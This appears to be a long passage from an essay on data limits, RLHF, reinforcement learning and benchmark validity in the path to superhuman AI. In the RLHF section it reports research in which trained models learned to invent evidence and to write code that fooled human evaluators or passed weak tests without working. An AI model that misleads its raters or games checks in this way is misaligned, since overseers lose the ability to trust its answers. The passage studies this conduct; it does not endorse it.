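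The same trend would put the largest training sets of 2026 at nearly 60 trillion tokens. The developers who publish their figures are well below that. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion, and the figures from 2026 are 22 trillion for K2-Horizon, 12.5 trillion in *Motif 3* (2026), 10.6 trillion in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) and 8.2 trillion in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Some of these tokens are not human text. The leading companies rarely publish such numbers and may be closer to the limit.

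Developers also use more text than the roughly 20 tokens per weight that the Chinchilla result recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A small model is cheaper to run, so training one for much longer can be worthwhile for a product with many users. The K2 model with 7 billion weights, for example, was trained on about 3,000 tokens per weight.

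Under the corrected formula, training on all the remaining text would lower the loss by less than 0.02, because the data term falls only from 0.027 at 22 trillion tokens to 0.011 at 300 trillion. This is a large extrapolation, since the formula was fitted to runs that used at most 500 billion tokens. Running out of text could still matter, because ability doesn't follow the average loss closely and rare text about difficult subjects may matter more than its share of the tokens suggests.

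### Training on scarce data

A developer who can't find more text can train on the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the first repetition helps almost as much as new text, and that each later one helps less. In their formula repetition never does harm, but in practice a model can overfit, memorising its training text and getting worse at predicting anything else.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models to measure this harm. The models had between 15 million and 1 billion weights and went through between 50 million and 6 billion tokens up to 16 times. Their simplest formula adds a penalty to Hoffmann's:

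L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes through them and P is a constant. Repeated text still reduces the data term, but the penalty grows with every pass and is larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. A more detailed version fitted even better, and in it each pass adds more to the penalty than the one before.

Lovelace and colleagues then used the competing formulas to plan real training runs with 500 million tokens and the same amount of computation. The best choice was a model with 700 million weights and ten passes over the data under Hoffmann's formula, and 2.2 billion weights and three passes under the new one. The larger model's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, was 17.7, compared with 20.4 for the smaller one. They also tried much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that pulls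 a model's weights towards zero during training, and it cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

However, a bigger model can perform worse when data is fixed. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, developed a formula with separate terms for too small a model, too little training and overfitting. It forecast the largest runs better than competing formulas in 16 of 18 comparisons. According to the formula, any fixed amount of data has a best model size, beyond which the lowest achievable loss rises even with unlimited computation.

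How soon a developer reaches that size depends on the training method. Xu, Wu and colleagues trained models on only 100 million different tokens. A model with 257 million weights had a loss of 3.88 with ordinary weight decay, and strong, carefully tuned weight decay lowered it to 3.42. With the same approach, a model with 1.4 billion weights, or fourteen per token, reached 3.35. The researchers then added a second training task, predicting the next token while some of the earlier ones were hidden at random. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times the text.

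A factor of 1.3 is useful, but training sets were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year when Villalobos and colleagues made their forecast. At that rate, the gain equals less than four months of growth. The experiments were also tiny by current standards. The K2 Team used more than 3,000 times as much text as the largest collection in the study by Lovelace and colleagues, and nobody has shown that the same constants apply at that scale.

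The other option is synthetic data, text that one model writes for another to learn from. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought it had reliably helped only in fairly narrow subjects such as mathematics and coding. It has since become a major ingredient of pretraining. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's 22 trillion tokens are synthetic, and the developers of Motif 3, Mellum2 and A.X K2 also used synthetic text. The largest K2 model came first or second on most coding and agent tests in a comparison with four other open models, so a large share of synthetic text evidently doesn't have to ruin a model. We can't tell from this how much human text the synthetic text replaced, because that would take a comparison with a similar model trained without it.

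A model can't learn new facts about the world from text that another model made up. In the essay *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, von Werra discusses this problem and reports asking Claude for stories about a historic event. Three out of four were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. The essay describes two ways to get better text. Developers can give the model a source, such as a Wikipedia article, to supply the facts. Or they can check the results and keep only the good ones, for example by running a program's tests. Checking adds information that wasn't in the human text, namely which of the model's attempts worked.

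### Whether ability follows the data

Von Werra's main argument is that models are good at what they have plenty of data for and bad at nearly everything else. "If we had superhuman data," Von Werra writes in the essay, "we would train superhuman models by now." On this view, the hard tasks that remain are those where data is sparse, private or impossible to check.

Coding is the essay's strongest example. Early language models were bad at it, but they improved quickly once developers trained them on more of the work programmers have made public and cleaned up that data. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has 28 million public repositories, which contain finished programs along with the mistakes, corrections and arguments about them.

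The early models were bad at mathematics too, and good text about it was much scarcer. Developers searched the web for university exercises and had models write more. For one model, Qwen2.5-Math, they collected up to a trillion tokens this way. Von Werra accepts that larger models explain part of the progress but credits most of it to the data.

Laboratory science is harder because published papers mainly describe the final results. Failed experiments, odd measurements and conversations about what to try next rarely reach the web. Synthetic data can't easily fill this gap, because a computer can check a calculation, but someone usually has to run an experiment to check a claim about a chemical reaction. The K2 models fit this account fairly well, since they are strong at coding and the K2 Team names expert-level scientific reasoning as the largest model's main weakness.

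Coding and mathematics also have answers that a machine can check, and AI companies have worked especially hard on both, so we can't tell from these examples how much of the progress came from the data. According to Von Werra, the first generation of models was already good at recipes, gift ideas and advertisements, which are plentiful on the internet and have no automatic check. So data alone can apparently make a model competent. But models have most clearly outperformed the best people at other tasks, and reaching that level may require an automatic check.

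In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared foundation models for genomics, satellite images and time series (measurements repeated over time) with simple neural networks trained only on examples of the task at hand. The foundation models had been pretrained on massive amounts of data, but in all three fields the researchers could consistently find a simple network that, when carefully tuned, matched or beat the latest foundation models.

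Von Werra would partly expect this result, because the simple networks had exactly the data that the task required. But the foundation models gained no clear advantage from a huge amount of data from the right field, so quantity isn't enough. The study is limited as evidence about superhuman breadth because it compared machines with machines, not with people, and its foundation models were specialised ones from 2025 or earlier. A general model from 2026 could also write and train one of the simple networks itself, if its harness allowed it.

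The weakest part of the essay is its claim that there are "no notable signs of generalization". In the invented world of Abreu and colleagues, a model did better than guessing on questions that required facts from two experts, although no training text contained the answers. Williams reported that Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. That proof wasn't in anyone's training data either, though it belongs to a subject in which models have had a lot of practice.

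*Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on text alone became able to reason about images and use tools with them. Adding human-designed examples with images made it generalise worse. The developers think text alone worked because pretraining had already connected pictures with words. Von Werra could fairly reply that the pretraining data included pictures, but the model still acquired the skill without fine-tuning examples of it.

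These cases show that models can generalise, but not that they can generalise far enough to make up for missing data in fields like nursing or laboratory work. Puzzles designed to be unlike anything on the internet, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, test more directly how far models generalise.

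## What human feedback and reinforcement learning add

In pretraining and fine-tuning, a model learns from examples of what to write. In RLHF and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, it writes its own answers and learns from the scores they get. The argument that an imitator can't surpass its sources no longer applies directly, because an answer that nobody has written before can score highly. But the scores may be wrong, and the model may never produce a good answer to score.

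### How RLHF turns opinions into a reward

RLHF had an early success on a modest task, summarising Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a language model on summaries that the posters had written. They then paid labellers to choose the better of two summaries of the same post, and collected about 65,000 comparisons.

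Reinforcement learning needs a number for each summary, which a comparison doesn't provide. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the reward model, to give every summary a score r, so that the gap between two scores predicts which summary a labeller will choose:

P(labeller picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This formula is called the Bradley-Terry model. If two summaries have the same score, the labeller is equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring summary's chance of being preferred to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. The loss for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice. Pretraining uses the same loss, with P as the probability the language model gave to the actual next token.

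The first model then writes new summaries, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The full reward includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability of writing summary y for post x, π is the current model's probability, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model was not trained to assess but happens to score highly.

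This objective has an exact best solution, which Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use to analyse what such training can do:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ideal training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its score. Suppose the starting model writes a dull summary 50% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time. The excellent summary becomes more likely than the dull one once its score is higher by more than β ln 50, or about 3.9β. But an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its score.

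On the Reddit posts, labellers preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been fine-tuned. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion weights won about 65% of the time, even after the researchers corrected for its longer summaries. So the model came to write better summaries than the typical poster it had started by copying, though people on Reddit rarely put much work into a summary, which makes theirs easy to beat.

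In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to all kinds of requests. They hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. The contractors preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good behaviour, so some of the improvement came from getting the model to use abilities it already had.

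RLHF can train a model to outperform its teachers because judging work is often easier than doing it. Most people who couldn't write a good joke can still tell when one is funny. But judgements of short texts are noisy. In the Reddit study, the researchers agreed with each other on which summary was better only 73% of the time.

### When raters prefer the persuasive answer

RLHF stops improving a model's answers when raters can't tell a correct answer from a persuasive one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten engineering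 and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

The researchers could check these decisions because other people had answered the reading questions with no time limit and each program came with a full set of tests. They used two reward models for the reading task. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that people check programs in much the same way.

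| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training in any of the three cases. On the reading task with the first reward, the evaluators did worse than a coin flip after the model's training. They accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before it. The models learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but avoided the mistakes people usually look for.

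The models were small, with about 7 billion weights, and the time limits were strict. Raters with an hour for each passage would surely do better. But extra time won't always help if a system is meant to outperform the best people. The best lawyers, for example, may reject a legal strategy better than any they know. Silver and Sutton call this an "impenetrable ceiling" and argue that an agent can't discover better strategies if its rewards come from experts who judge its proposals in advance and underrate them.

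### Replacing the rater with a checker

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the rater with a program that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Training tries to maximise the average reward. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times and the software compares the attempts:

advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

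Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two out of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58.

The checker, rather than human skill, limits this kind of training. For example, a program can confirm two factors of a very large number by multiplying them, even if no person could have found them.

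A weak checker limits how much a model can improve. In the programming experiment, the model learned to pass the two simple tests with programs that didn't fully work. In mathematics, a checker that tests only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses and bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. If "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer, the model scores higher on average by guessing.

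Game-playing systems are the best precedent for passing human level in this way. Silver and Sutton point to AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and discovered strategies that changed how people play both games. One advantage of self-play is that the rules determine who won, so the system can't get credit for a false win. Another is that the system's opponent is always as strong as it is, so it always has both wins and losses to learn from. A model trained on a fixed set of mathematics problems has no such opponent and may fail the hardest ones every time.

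Another difference, described in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is that a Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from, while a language model chooses from many thousands of tokens at every step. Two Go players making random moves will still finish a game with a winner, but a model picking random tokens would practically never write a correct proof. Language models therefore need pretraining before reinforcement learning can start, but pretraining also restricts what they try. An attempt very different from anything the pretrained model would write is probably nonsense.

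AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics, shows that a system that starts from human data doesn't have to stay at human level. According to Silver and Sutton, it began with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more with feedback from a proof-checking program. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Formal proofs suit this method unusually well because the checker verifies every step.

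### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

A model that gets more answers right after reinforcement learning may have learned something new. It may also have become more reliable at something it could already do occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers give the pretrained model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

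pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. With a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 23%. If the model can't solve the problem at all, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this follows from the GRPO formula. When every attempt gets a reward of 0, the average is also 0, so every advantage is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to training.

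Yue and colleagues found that pretrained models did surprisingly well when given many attempts at a problem. They further trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. After 450 training steps, its success rate on the first attempt rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. They saw the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the pretrained model solved 23 when given many attempts. A trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

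Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the pretrained model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one fully correct solution for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and narrows the range of what it tries. Finding those solutions more reliably is still valuable, since someone who can't check 256 answers needs the first one to be right. But if reinforcement learning can do nothing more, the trained model won't solve any problem that was beyond the pretrained model.

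Two experiments from 2026 support this conclusion. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught small models to do arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, models that had seen only one strategy levelled off at 50% to 60% accuracy. A model that had seen both learned which one to use and reached at least 95%. None of the models invented a strategy it hadn't seen.

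The other experiment used easier problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before the training but solved afterward. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. It was already right 23.5% of the time on a single attempt, so these problems can't show whether the training helps with very hard ones.

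#### Evidence for new abilities

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the most detailed evidence on the other side in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They invented a puzzle so that they would know exactly what their model had seen in pretraining. The puzzle's rules replace some letters in a string with others, such as "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". The model first learned single replacements, and then reinforcement learning rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter. The model had only 256 tokens for its working, too few to solve the harder puzzles one rule at a time.

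On the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model failed in all 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such puzzles within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a", although nobody had shown it these shortcuts or rewarded them directly.

Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts improved it quickly, but the gains soon levelled off. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step, and fine-tuning trains the model to repeat it. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts, so it discourages steps that appear more often in them than in successful ones.

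They then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on simplifying logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty, with 40 circuits each, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also applied a shortcut that its training had never required, correctly simplifying 7 of the 9 circuits where it was useful.

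These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach models new procedures, but weaker evidence that it lets them solve problems they otherwise couldn't. The starting models failed mainly because they ran out of tokens, and with more they might have solved the same puzzles using the steps they already knew.

The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. In the puzzle experiment, merged steps became common only after about 5,000 training steps, while Yue and colleagues stopped at 450. Training steps in different experiments aren't directly comparable, but a short run could easily miss a late improvement. The shortcuts also depended on pretraining, and never reliably appeared when the pretraining data showed replacements mostly in isolation instead of in chains.

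Tools may also help reinforcement learning extend what a model can do. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for information, then gave it 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required two searches, with the second depending on what the first found. It solved five questions that the original model couldn't and failed one that the original could solve. On 100 questions with two independent searches, it again gained five and lost one. Either result alone could easily be chance. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 20% of the time in one set and about 4% of the time in the two sets combined, so the effect is probably real but small.

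#### Combining skills

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability the model already has. A language model gives every possible text some tiny probability, so in theory it could produce any proof by luck. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce with a realistic number of attempts. They call training "capability elicitation" if it makes those answers more likely and "capability creation" if it brings new answers within reach.

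Under this definition, many small improvements can add up to a new ability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts, so training on it directly would be hopeless. But if training on easier problems raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model will solve the whole problem about 35% of the time.

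This works only if the model learns to put the steps together. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that small models could carry out each step reliably and still learn nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution. After a modest number of worked examples of combined steps, they made large gains from reinforcement learning. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar gap in mathematics. Models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

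Training on combined problems works better than training on ordinary ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on problems with two linked parts improved on problems with three. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% for one trained on ordinary problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on and to build solutions with new structures, though some structures remained difficult.

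Cai and colleagues used a teacher to help models solve problems they always failed. In each of three rounds, they found 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But a model that is already better than everyone at a task has no teacher, so it would have to learn to solve such problems through a series of easier ones, or by using tools and much more search.

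All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, mostly with fewer than 10 billion weights. They show that reinforcement learning can do more than make a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, but they don't show how much more it can do in the largest models.

### What more training costs

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute on hard problems because the model learns nothing from most attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, eight attempts will all fail about 92% of the time. At a 0.1% chance, they will all fail more than 99% of the time. Long attempts take even more compute, since a model may write thousands of tokens, or work for hours, before receiving a single reward of 0 or 1.

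In Yue and colleagues' experiments, extending training from 150 to 450 steps raised first-attempt accuracy from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on new ones, a gain about a fifth as large. The model trained repeatedly on the same 2,000 problems, so a larger set would probably have helped more. Drawing more samples didn't reliably help. One method drew three to six times as many samples per batch as the others but scored 26.5% on new problems, slightly below the 28.1% of a method that drew fewer.

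Increasing this kind of training is cheap only while it makes up a small part of a developer's computing budget. If it uses 1% of the budget, a tenfold increase raises total spending by 9%. Once it uses half, a tenfold increase makes total spending 5.5 times as large. Rapid progress while the share is small therefore doesn't show that progress will continue at the same rate.

Developers may not have to repeat the full reinforcement learning process for every model. Von Werra notes in *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* that after the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train its R1 model to reason, simple fine-tuning on R1's answers gave smaller models much of the same skill. Von Werra suggests that reinforcement learning environments may end up being used mainly to generate data for fine-tuning. Yue and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning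 could solve problems its own pretrained version couldn't. However, this kind of fine-tuning can only pass on abilities that another model already has.

### Tasks without a checker

To be superhuman at all human tasks, a system would have to outperform the best people at tasks such as comforting a patient or deciding which research question is worth ten years of work. No program can check these the way it checks a sum. Training on checkable tasks could still help if it taught general habits, such as considering alternatives and correcting mistakes, that carried over to tasks that a program can't check.

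There is little direct evidence that this happens. Zhai and colleagues tested whether training a model to search improved its mathematics, which they had left out of the training. The model solved 84 of 100 problems both before and after, although three of the problems it solved were different. This was one small experiment with 200 training questions, and both skills have checkable answers, so it can't show whether practice at mathematics would improve advice or fiction. Even closely related skills transfer unevenly. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks improves the individual skills, but that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

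RLHF has transferred to some tasks that have no automatic check. Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, and it also wrote news summaries almost as good as the human ones without training on news. InstructGPT followed some instructions in languages that were rare in its fine-tuning data. But people judged these results, so the approach still depends on raters recognising better work.

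Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* proposes a different source of rewards, the consequences of an agent's actions. Someone who eats a cake can report whether it was good, which an expert reading the recipe can only predict. A fitness assistant could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and a tutor from exam results. Agents would keep learning for years instead of starting over with each conversation, and data from their own experience would eventually far exceed the data from people.

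Silver and Sutton argue that human data can't replace testing ideas against the world, because the data contains human mistakes. A model trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago by Newton's laws. People moved beyond each view by testing it. In a talk reported by Physics World, Silver said that giving AI the knowledge people already have doesn't answer the deepest question of how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

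The proposal would remove the limit set by raters' judgement, but a measurable consequence can also be a poor test of whether an assistant has helped. An assistant rewarded for daily steps might encourage someone with an injured knee to keep walking. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users adjust the reward by saying how satisfied they are. This brings back human judgement, though people would be judging results they have experienced instead of proposed actions.

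Slow feedback is harder to overcome. AlphaProof could learn from 100 million proofs because a computer checks each one quickly. Nobody can run 100 million clinical trials, and the consequences of a school reform may take 20 years to appear. An agent could practise in a simulation or learn to predict the consequences of its actions, but it would then rely on a model of the world that may be wrong in the same cases where people are wrong.

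## Exam scores and tests of unfamiliar problems

Reinforcement learning works best when a machine can check the answers, as it can on most exams. Exams also come with scores from human test-takers, so companies and journalists often cite a model's exam results as evidence that it outperforms people. Such comparisons are easy to get wrong, as a famous result from 2023 shows.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

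In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model scored 298 out of 400, better than about 90% of test-takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, better than about 10%.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out who these test-takers were. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. The closest match was a chart for the Illinois bar exam of February 2019. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than the July group. Martínez therefore worked out where the same score would place GPT-4 in other groups:

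| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. Even so, the choice of group clearly matters a lot. On the scale that Morris and colleagues proposed, a system at the 90th percentile of skilled adults is an "Expert", and one below the 50th isn't yet "Competent". GPT-4 could be rated either way, depending on whether the skilled adults were mostly people retaking the exam or people who had passed it. It wasn't close to the best human score in either case.

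The score of 298 was also uncertain. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 got 75.6% of questions right, compared with 75.7% originally. But its score depended on the prompt. It got 70.9% right with little more than "Please answer the following question" and 79.5% with the best prompt, which included worked examples. Among people who had passed, those scores would be at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. The essay score is harder to trust because the lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays compared them with published examples of good answers, without the official marking guidelines or the training that bar examiners receive.

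### Leaked questions and practice

Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect took the bar exam with open books, because it had trained on an enormous amount of text, while people take the exam without books. The comparison becomes much less fair if the training text contains the exam itself. Such contamination can let a model repeat a memorised answer without being able to solve a similar problem. Developers search their training data for copies of test questions, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but they can easily miss paraphrases or translations.

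A model can also improve its score by practising for a test without seeing any of the questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) measured this effect by comparing 53 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models trained after November 2023 scored higher than older models pretrained with the same amount of computation, by an average of 7 percentage points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K.

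The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and tested it again. The gap between old and new models disappeared. The older models improved a lot, many of them from the level of random guessing, while the newer ones improved only a little, presumably because their developers had already trained them on similar material.

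To check this explanation, the researchers gave the practice to a randomly chosen half of the older models. This produced a gap like the original one, which disappeared after all the models received further practice. Leaked questions are probably not the main cause of the original gap. On two other tests, newer models seemed to have no special advantage when they answered by completing a sentence, but they gained one when the same material was presented as multiple-choice questions, apparently because they had become better at that format.

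Practice also explains some abilities that seem to emerge suddenly in large models. With more practice, models began to do better than chance at smaller sizes, until the sudden jump largely disappeared. This happened on MMLU, where changing how the test was scored had not been enough to explain the jump.

People who take the bar exam also practise like this, and it isn't cheating. But a higher score may reflect familiarity with a type of question instead of a better grasp of the subject. The models in the study were small by the standards of 2026, and a lack of practice at multiple choice is unlikely to hold back any leading model today. But developers can give models the same kind of practice for newer tests, so a model can become familiar with a test's format even if the questions stay secret.

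### The hardest exams in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, compares Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, three Claude models from Anthropic and one Gemini model from Google. These are the best scores for each model at any level of reasoning effort, and a dash means that OpenAI gave no score:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools |
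|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 97.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 83.0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 87.8% | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 87.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 73.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | – | – |

GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions meant to be hard to answer with a web search. All six models score within 3.4 points of each other, so the test is no longer much use for ranking them. With scores this high, mistakes in the answer key could account for a good part of the points the models still lose. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade models' answers. They found that some evaluations were broken and that models had nearly reached the top of the leading physics benchmarks.

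FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 as recently as early 2026. Fable 5 later scored 88% in tests by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath. The software company Vellum points out that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it. That access could have helped OpenAI's Astra, but it can't explain why Anthropic's models improved so much.

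*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) covers far more subjects. According to Neuroscience News, nearly 1,000 researchers contributed to its 2,500 questions, on topics from ancient Palmyrene inscriptions to the microscopic anatomy of birds. Astra's 57.2% was the lowest of the four scores in OpenAI's table, although the same model got nearly everything right on FrontierMath. OpenAI doesn't explain this. A plausible explanation is that the exam rewards obscure knowledge, which mathematical skill doesn't provide. Mistakes in the answer key are unlikely to be the reason, since they should lower the other models' scores too.

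It is hard to say whether 65% on this exam is superhuman. Probably nobody could score that high alone, because nobody is an expert in so many fields. But the person who wrote a question presumably knows the answer, so for each question in the 35% that Fable 5.1 got wrong, at least one specialist should do better. Cunningham's distinction applies here, because a model can beat the best single person over a whole test and still lose to specialists on many of its questions.

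### Physics problems that nobody had published

Unpublished problems reduce the risk of contamination. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 such problems from specialists in theoretical physics. As far as the researchers know, none of the answers was publicly available at the time of the test. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field much longer.

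One problem is to calculate the Page time, a quantity from the theory of black holes, in a four-dimensional model. A published paper contains the solution to a similar problem in five dimensions. To solve the new one, a physicist would find that paper, adapt its equations, and write a program that handles the points where ordinary numerical methods fail. A physicist who had co-written the paper did this in about a day.

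The researchers tested five AI agents with two sets of tools. With web search and the ability to run programs, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and two open-weight models solved 27 and 21. Without web search, Astra and Opus each solved 46. Many problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, so the researchers concluded that the leading models have memorised much of the physics literature.

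With web search, Astra failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that could have produced a given curve. No other model solved it. The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they took these to the specialists who had supplied the problems, the specialists' own solutions turned out to contain subtle errors and Astra's answers were right.

That is unusually good evidence of performance above expert level, because each problem's comparison is with the right expert. Chandra and colleagues write that some models "may have already surpassed the best human researchers" at concrete calculations. But the specialists weren't competing for accuracy, and since the extra checks began with Astra's apparent mistakes, an error that both Astra and a specialist made could have gone unnoticed. Each agent also went through the problems only once. Astra got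 49 of 50 right, so its true success rate on problems like these could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to nearly 100%. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so a leak is possible.

The researchers graded only the final answers, most of which were numbers that are very hard to guess. *PHYRD* (2026), another collection of physics problems, starts from the principle that a matching number doesn't prove the argument behind it is valid. The argument's validity matters more to someone who wants to build on it than to someone who just needs the number.

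### Games without instructions

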